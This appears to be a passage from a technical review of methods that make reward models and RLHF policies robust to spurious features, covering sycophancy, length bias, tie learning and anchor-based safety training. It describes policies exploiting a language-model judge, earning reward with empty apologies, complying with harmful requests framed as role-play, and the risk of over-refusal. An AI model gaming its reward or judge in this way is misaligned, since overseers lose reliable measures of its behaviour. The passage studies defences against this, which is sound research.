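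The bins serve as environments, but the penalty compares distributions of the model's output and does not test whether a prediction rule is optimal in each bin, so it is not an IRM-type penalty. It therefore has the same weakness as the domain-adaptation methods that ruled out the cause X₁ in the three-variable example. If longer answers are better on average, a correct reward depends on length and violates the condition. A *conditional* version avoids part of this problem by comparing bins separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones.

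The sycophancy experiment illustrates the difference between the unconditional and conditional penalties. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with a probability of 80% and to the rejected answer with a probability of 20%. Chosen answers make up 80% of the answers with the phrase and 20% of those without it. A reward model that separated good answers from bad would give these two groups different scores, which the unconditional penalty discourages. The conditional penalty does not, because it compares the groups only among answers with the same label.

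After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of the test prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. The ordinary reward model was trained on the same data, so the reduction is due to the penalty. But the phrase was always true, because the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt. The experiment therefore measures how well the method suppresses a phrase and provides little evidence about agreement with users who are wrong.

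In another experiment, the models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which all positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias measures how strongly the models tend to base the label on the concept, so zero is best.

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy and bias | Conditional: accuracy and bias | Unconditional: accuracy and bias |
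|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% and 13.9 | 98.6% and 0.6 | 97.7% and 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9% and 18.2 | 57.6% and 6.2 | 88.0% and 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% and 9.9 | 82.4% and 1.8 | 65.3% and 2.3 |

The conditional version had the lowest bias on all three datasets, but it lost 16 points of accuracy on IMDB film reviews. This loss would not be visible from the bias score alone, because a model that guesses also has no bias. On a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the unconditional version did best, with an average score of 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model. No version was best on every test, so a user would have to choose one for each bias.

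Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, start from the same named features but first learn a representation that separates what depends on Z from what does not. They prove that two values of Z can be enough to recover the independent part if a change in Z affects every event involving the dependent part. They then fit the reward model to the independent part only. On sycophancy data, which include users who suggest a wrong answer, their method's worst accuracy across test sets with varying correlations was 63%, compared with 54% for the causal reward model and 47% for an ordinary one. In a test of concept bias, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. Random scores reached 49% in both tests, so even the best method was not far above chance.

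Their second theorem does not require a named feature and is closer to IRM's use of environments. Each annotator has a separate reward function, and the method keeps the features that all of them use. This recovers the right features if every annotator relies on all the good ones and no spurious feature influences everyone. Length may well violate the second condition, as in the example where both groups favoured longer answers equally. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a named feature.

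### Splitting the representation

A list of named features will always be incomplete. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use neither a list nor environments. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from the causal part only. Four further terms shape the division:

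- An information bottleneck limits how much the causal part can hold.
- A similar term keeps the non-causal part close to a standard Gaussian.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the non-causal part, and the representation learns to make it fail.
- A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together.

The reward may still depend on length under this arrangement. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, the second predictor can use it, so training drives length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length, which favours encoding it in the causal part, where it can influence the reward. The bottleneck discourages information that does not help predict choices, but length does help. The objective also does not compare two conditions in which length predicts choices to different degrees.

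The experiments nevertheless show a clear improvement. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in testing. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that uses a bottleneck without the split, and 1.7 points for CausalRM. On maths problems from new sources, CausalRM chose the better solution in 85.6% of pairs and the ordinary reward model in 83.0%. After RLHF, the policy trained with CausalRM gave the right final answer to 89.6% of such problems and the one trained with the ordinary reward model to 83.1%, although GoalRM, a rival method, reached 88.5%. CausalRM seems to work better than its causal justification would suggest, and the reason is unclear.

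### Ties between equally good answers

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and uses β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguish two ways DPO picks up spurious features. A feature may be more common in the winning answers, or it may correlate with differences in quality and so also predict the winner. Both depend on the distribution of the data, so more comparisons from the same source do not help.

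Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, with the winner decided by a coin toss. If m is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers, the expected loss on a tie is

−½·[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is close to log 2 + m²/8 when m is small. A tie is a change to the data, not a penalty added to the loss, but its effect is that of a penalty on the squared reward difference between two versions of the same content. The two versions play the part of environments. If the loss on every tie is at its minimum, the policy's implicit reward ignores the changes made in those ties, but it may still respond to other spurious features.

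Some ties are more useful to train on than others. If m is zero, training on the tie changes nothing. For log-linear policies whose ties have Gaussian feature differences, Moya and colleagues prove that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), to first order. A tie with m = 2 should therefore help about twelve times as much as one with m = 0.5. The selection rule of theirs that needs the least compute picks the ties with the largest absolute m, which requires only running the policy and the reference model on each answer.

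They tested the rule on a small Llama model that recommends hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 ties drawn at random. In a second task, in which safe answers usually contained more emojis during training, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Random selection is a good control for the rule because the number of ties is the same. But the researchers constructed the spurious features and knew how to change them without affecting quality. With natural preference data, someone would first have to find such changes.

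### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a method suppresses one named feature, in this case answer length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted λ/100 from the reward for each token of the answer, with four runs for each value of λ.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
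|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and was right less often. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the effect may be more direct, since expressions of doubt take up words and a policy penalised for length will drop them.

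Tests of the reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting policies for the same corrected reward model. Every measurement on the fixed answers is identical in the four cases, even if the true quality of each answer is known. After training, one policy improves cleanly, one improves but acquires another bias, one exchanges one bias for another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The outcome depends on the answers that the trained policy writes, which are not in the test set.

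They therefore recommend measuring several biases at once in the trained policy's own answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on mitigation they surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution. Twelve show an improvement on the policy's answers, but without the necessary measurements of other biases.

An IRM-type penalty is not specific to one feature, so it could in principle act on length and confidence together, but only if the usefulness of each varied between the training environments. The policy's later answers form a new environment, so the usual limits on the penalty's guarantees would apply to them.

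### Different wordings of one request

A model may refuse a harmful request that is stated plainly but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat each wording or format of the same intent as an environment, which they call a context. The risk in a context is the negative of the policy's expected reward there.

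The contexts differ in how reliably one can score the answers. A simple rule can check multiple-choice or true/false answers, but another language model has to judge free-form text, and the policy may learn to exploit that judge. Wang, Yao and colleagues call the rule-checkable contexts *anchors* and the others *open contexts*. They argue that V-REx, which treats all contexts alike, can damage performance on the anchors.

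Let R_a be the risk in an anchor and R_o the risk in an open context. With two contexts, the average risk plus λ times the variance is

½·(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)·(R_a − R_o)².

The objective's derivatives are the same update weights as in adversarial training, here for two environments: ½·[1 − λ(R_o − R_a)] for the anchor's risk R_a and ½·[1 + λ(R_o − R_a)] for R_o. When the anchor's risk is low enough that λ(R_o − R_a) exceeds 1, the derivative with respect to R_a is negative, so the objective improves if the anchor's risk rises.

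Suppose the anchor risk R_a is 0.1, the open risk R_o is 0.6 and λ is 4. The gap is 0.5 and λ times the gap is 2, so the objective's derivatives are −0.5 with respect to R_a and 1.5 with respect to R_o. The objective is the mean risk of 0.35 plus a penalty of 0.25, or 0.60. If R_a rises to 0.2 and R_o stays the same, the objective falls to 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56, although the model has not improved on either risk. With R_o fixed at 0.6, the objective is lowest when R_a is 0.35.

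(In their main text, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the penalty's contribution to the update as proportional to −(R_o − R_a)∇R_a, which would lower the anchor's risk. The sign should be positive. Their conclusion that the risk rises is correct, and so is the threshold in their appendix.)

The anchor can improve even when the derivative is negative, because both risks depend on the same weights. In the example, if the gradients of the two risks have equal length, a small step lowers the anchor's risk whenever the cosine between them is above ⅓, because the push towards better open answers then helps the anchor more than the penalty harms it. Two wordings of one request may well have gradients that similar, so experiments are needed to determine whether the damage occurs.

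### Holding the anchor fixed

Wang, Yao and colleagues replace the variance with a one-sided penalty, *anchor invariance regularisation* (AIR):

Σ (R_c − sg[R_a])², summed over the open contexts c.

The *stop-gradient* sg[·] leaves the value of R_a unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The penalty's gradient therefore comes only from the open contexts. In the example above, the variance penalty with λ = 4 equals the squared gap. AIR with a weight of 1 also adds the squared gap, but the derivatives are now 0.5 for the anchor and 1.5 for the open context. The open context's derivative is the same as before, and the anchor's has the right sign again. Updates driven by the open context can still make the anchor worse through shared weights.

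The policy samples its answers, so one cannot differentiate the reward of an answer directly. The usual identity for policy gradients gives ∇R_c = −E[r·∇log π(y|x)], and therefore

∇(R_c − sg[R_a])² = −E[2·(R_c − R_a)·r·∇log π(y|x)].

Each open answer y with reward r adds λ·Δ·r·log π(y|x) to the maximised training objective, where Δ is the anchors' average reward minus the open prompt's. If the open prompt's average is lower, Δ is positive and the term raises the probability of answers with positive reward. If its average is higher, Δ is negative and the term lowers their probability, on the assumption that the extra reward comes from exploiting the judge.

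Estimating Δ requires matching prompts in the training data. For each maths problem, moral dilemma or harmful request, the researchers build a set of anchors and open variants, and each training step uses some of both. The policy generates three answers to every prompt. The main algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. AIR uses the same answers to compare average rewards between prompts, so it needs no additional sampling. Unlike ILU, the unlearning method, it computes its penalty from the same rewards as the main objective.

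### What anchoring achieved

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and maths. The "new" prompts in the table were generated with different models and procedures than the training prompts. GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the training judge, scored the open-ended test answers. The main measure is group accuracy, the share of prompt sets in which the model gets every variant right. This is stricter than accuracy on individual prompts. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the new safety prompts correctly but got only 26% of the sets completely right.

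| Method | Safety, familiar and new | Moral, familiar and new | Maths, familiar and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% and 13.7% | 34.3% and 14.7% | 64.6% and 40.7% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.4% and 8.8% | 7.2% and 3.7% | 60.7% and 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% and 60.8% | 59.9% and 47.8% | 63.7% and 61.1% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 12.71% and 33.49%, which are percentage points averaged over the three domains. On familiar prompts, average group accuracy rose from 56.69% to 69.40%, a relative gain of 22%. On new prompts, it more than doubled, from 23.05% to 56.54%.

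All three methods trained on the same sets of prompts, and GRPO alone corresponds to a penalty weight of zero, so additional data cannot explain the gain. AIR also helped with GSPO, a related algorithm, raising average group accuracy on new prompts from 30.2% to 54.8%. The gain is concentrated in safety and moral reasoning. On maths, AIR slightly lowered the score for familiar prompts with GRPO and for new prompts with GSPO. The percentages imply about 100 to 140 prompt sets per domain and split, so a change of three or four points is within sampling error, but the gains of more than 30 points on new safety and moral prompts exceed it.

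The comparison with V-REx is less secure. Its losses on safety and moral reasoning fit the theory, as does its small loss on familiar maths prompts, where rules can check most answers and the contexts differ less in reliability. But the paper gives no penalty weight for V-REx. Rewards ranged from −2 to 3.75, so with two contexts the gap cannot exceed 5.75, and the push on the anchor reverses only if λ is above about 0.17. AIR used λ = 0.0008. If V-REx used a similar weight, the reversal cannot have caused the losses, although this threshold is only approximate because GRPO rescales the rewards. Unlike all the other scores in their columns, the V-REx scores for familiar safety and moral prompts do not correspond to whole numbers of sets. They might be averages over several runs.

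The small weight also raises a question about where AIR's gain comes from. With λ = 0.0008, the factor λ·Δ·r cannot exceed about 0.017, while GRPO's normalised rewards are typically around 1. AIR's term can dominate only when all three answers to a prompt earn the same reward. GRPO then provides no training signal for that prompt, but AIR still lowers the probability of the answers if all of them failed and the anchors did better. Some of the gain may come from this extra signal rather than from agreement between contexts. Replacing Δ with a positive constant would test this. The researchers varied λ and found the best balance between 0.0008 and 0.001, with lower accuracy at much larger values.

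They also measured how far apart the model's internal representations of different wordings lie. The average distance from the centre of each set fell from 86.5 with GRPO to 71.5 with AIR. This is consistent with the model treating the wordings more alike, but the distance would also shrink if all the representations became smaller.

In a further test, they replaced the judge for open answers with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry", and kept the strict checks on the anchors. Both policies learned to earn nearly the full reward. According to a proper judge, however, the GRPO policy's answers were poor, while the policy trained with AIR recovered much of its ability to answer safely. The penalty's final value cannot explain this result, because the penalty compares average rewards and the faulty rule gives the same reward to an empty apology as to a real refusal.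 AIR may have helped earlier in training. While the reward on open answers was higher than the reward on the anchors, Δ was negative and slowed the policy's learning of the shortcut, which gave training on the anchors more time to influence the open answers.

### When the anchor is a poor guide

None of the experiments uses a bad anchor, but the formulas show what would happen. Suppose the model writes good free answers but often fails the multiple-choice version, perhaps because it mishandles the format. Let the anchor's risk be 0.6 and the open risk 0.1, the reverse of the earlier example. With a weight of 1, the derivative with respect to the open risk is ½ + 2·(0.1 − 0.6) = −0.5, so the objective improves when the good open answers get worse. V-REx with λ = 4 would have the same derivative. AIR thus prevents this failure for the anchor but not for the open contexts, where making the answers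 worse is desirable only if their high rewards are undeserved.

The penalty can even raise the probability of a bad answer. With Δ = −0.5, an answer with a reward of −2 gets a weight of +λ, which makes it more likely, while an answer with a reward of 3.75 gets −1.9λ. At the value of λ used in the experiments, GRPO's own term would normally outweigh this effect.

An anchor can also be too easy. A model might always pick "refuse" from a list of options but still comply when it writes freely. The anchor's reward is then high and Δ is positive, so AIR reinforces whatever the judge of the open answers rewards. This helps if the judge is reliable. But if the policy has found answers that the judge wrongly rewards, and they still score below the anchor, AIR reinforces those answers.

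Finally, the penalty compares only rewards, not answers. Suppose the answer key for a moral dilemma is wrong and the judge of the open version is right. A model that gives the wrong answer in the keyed version and the opposite answer in the open one earns full reward in both, and its penalty is zero. Equal reward therefore implies consistent behaviour only if the scoring rules apply the same standard for a good answer. That is hard to ensure in moral reasoning, where the anchors are unambiguous scenarios and the open variants are dilemmas under uncertainty. In safety, the remaining danger is that the model refuses too much. The maths scores show that the trained model did not refuse everything, but a harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous.
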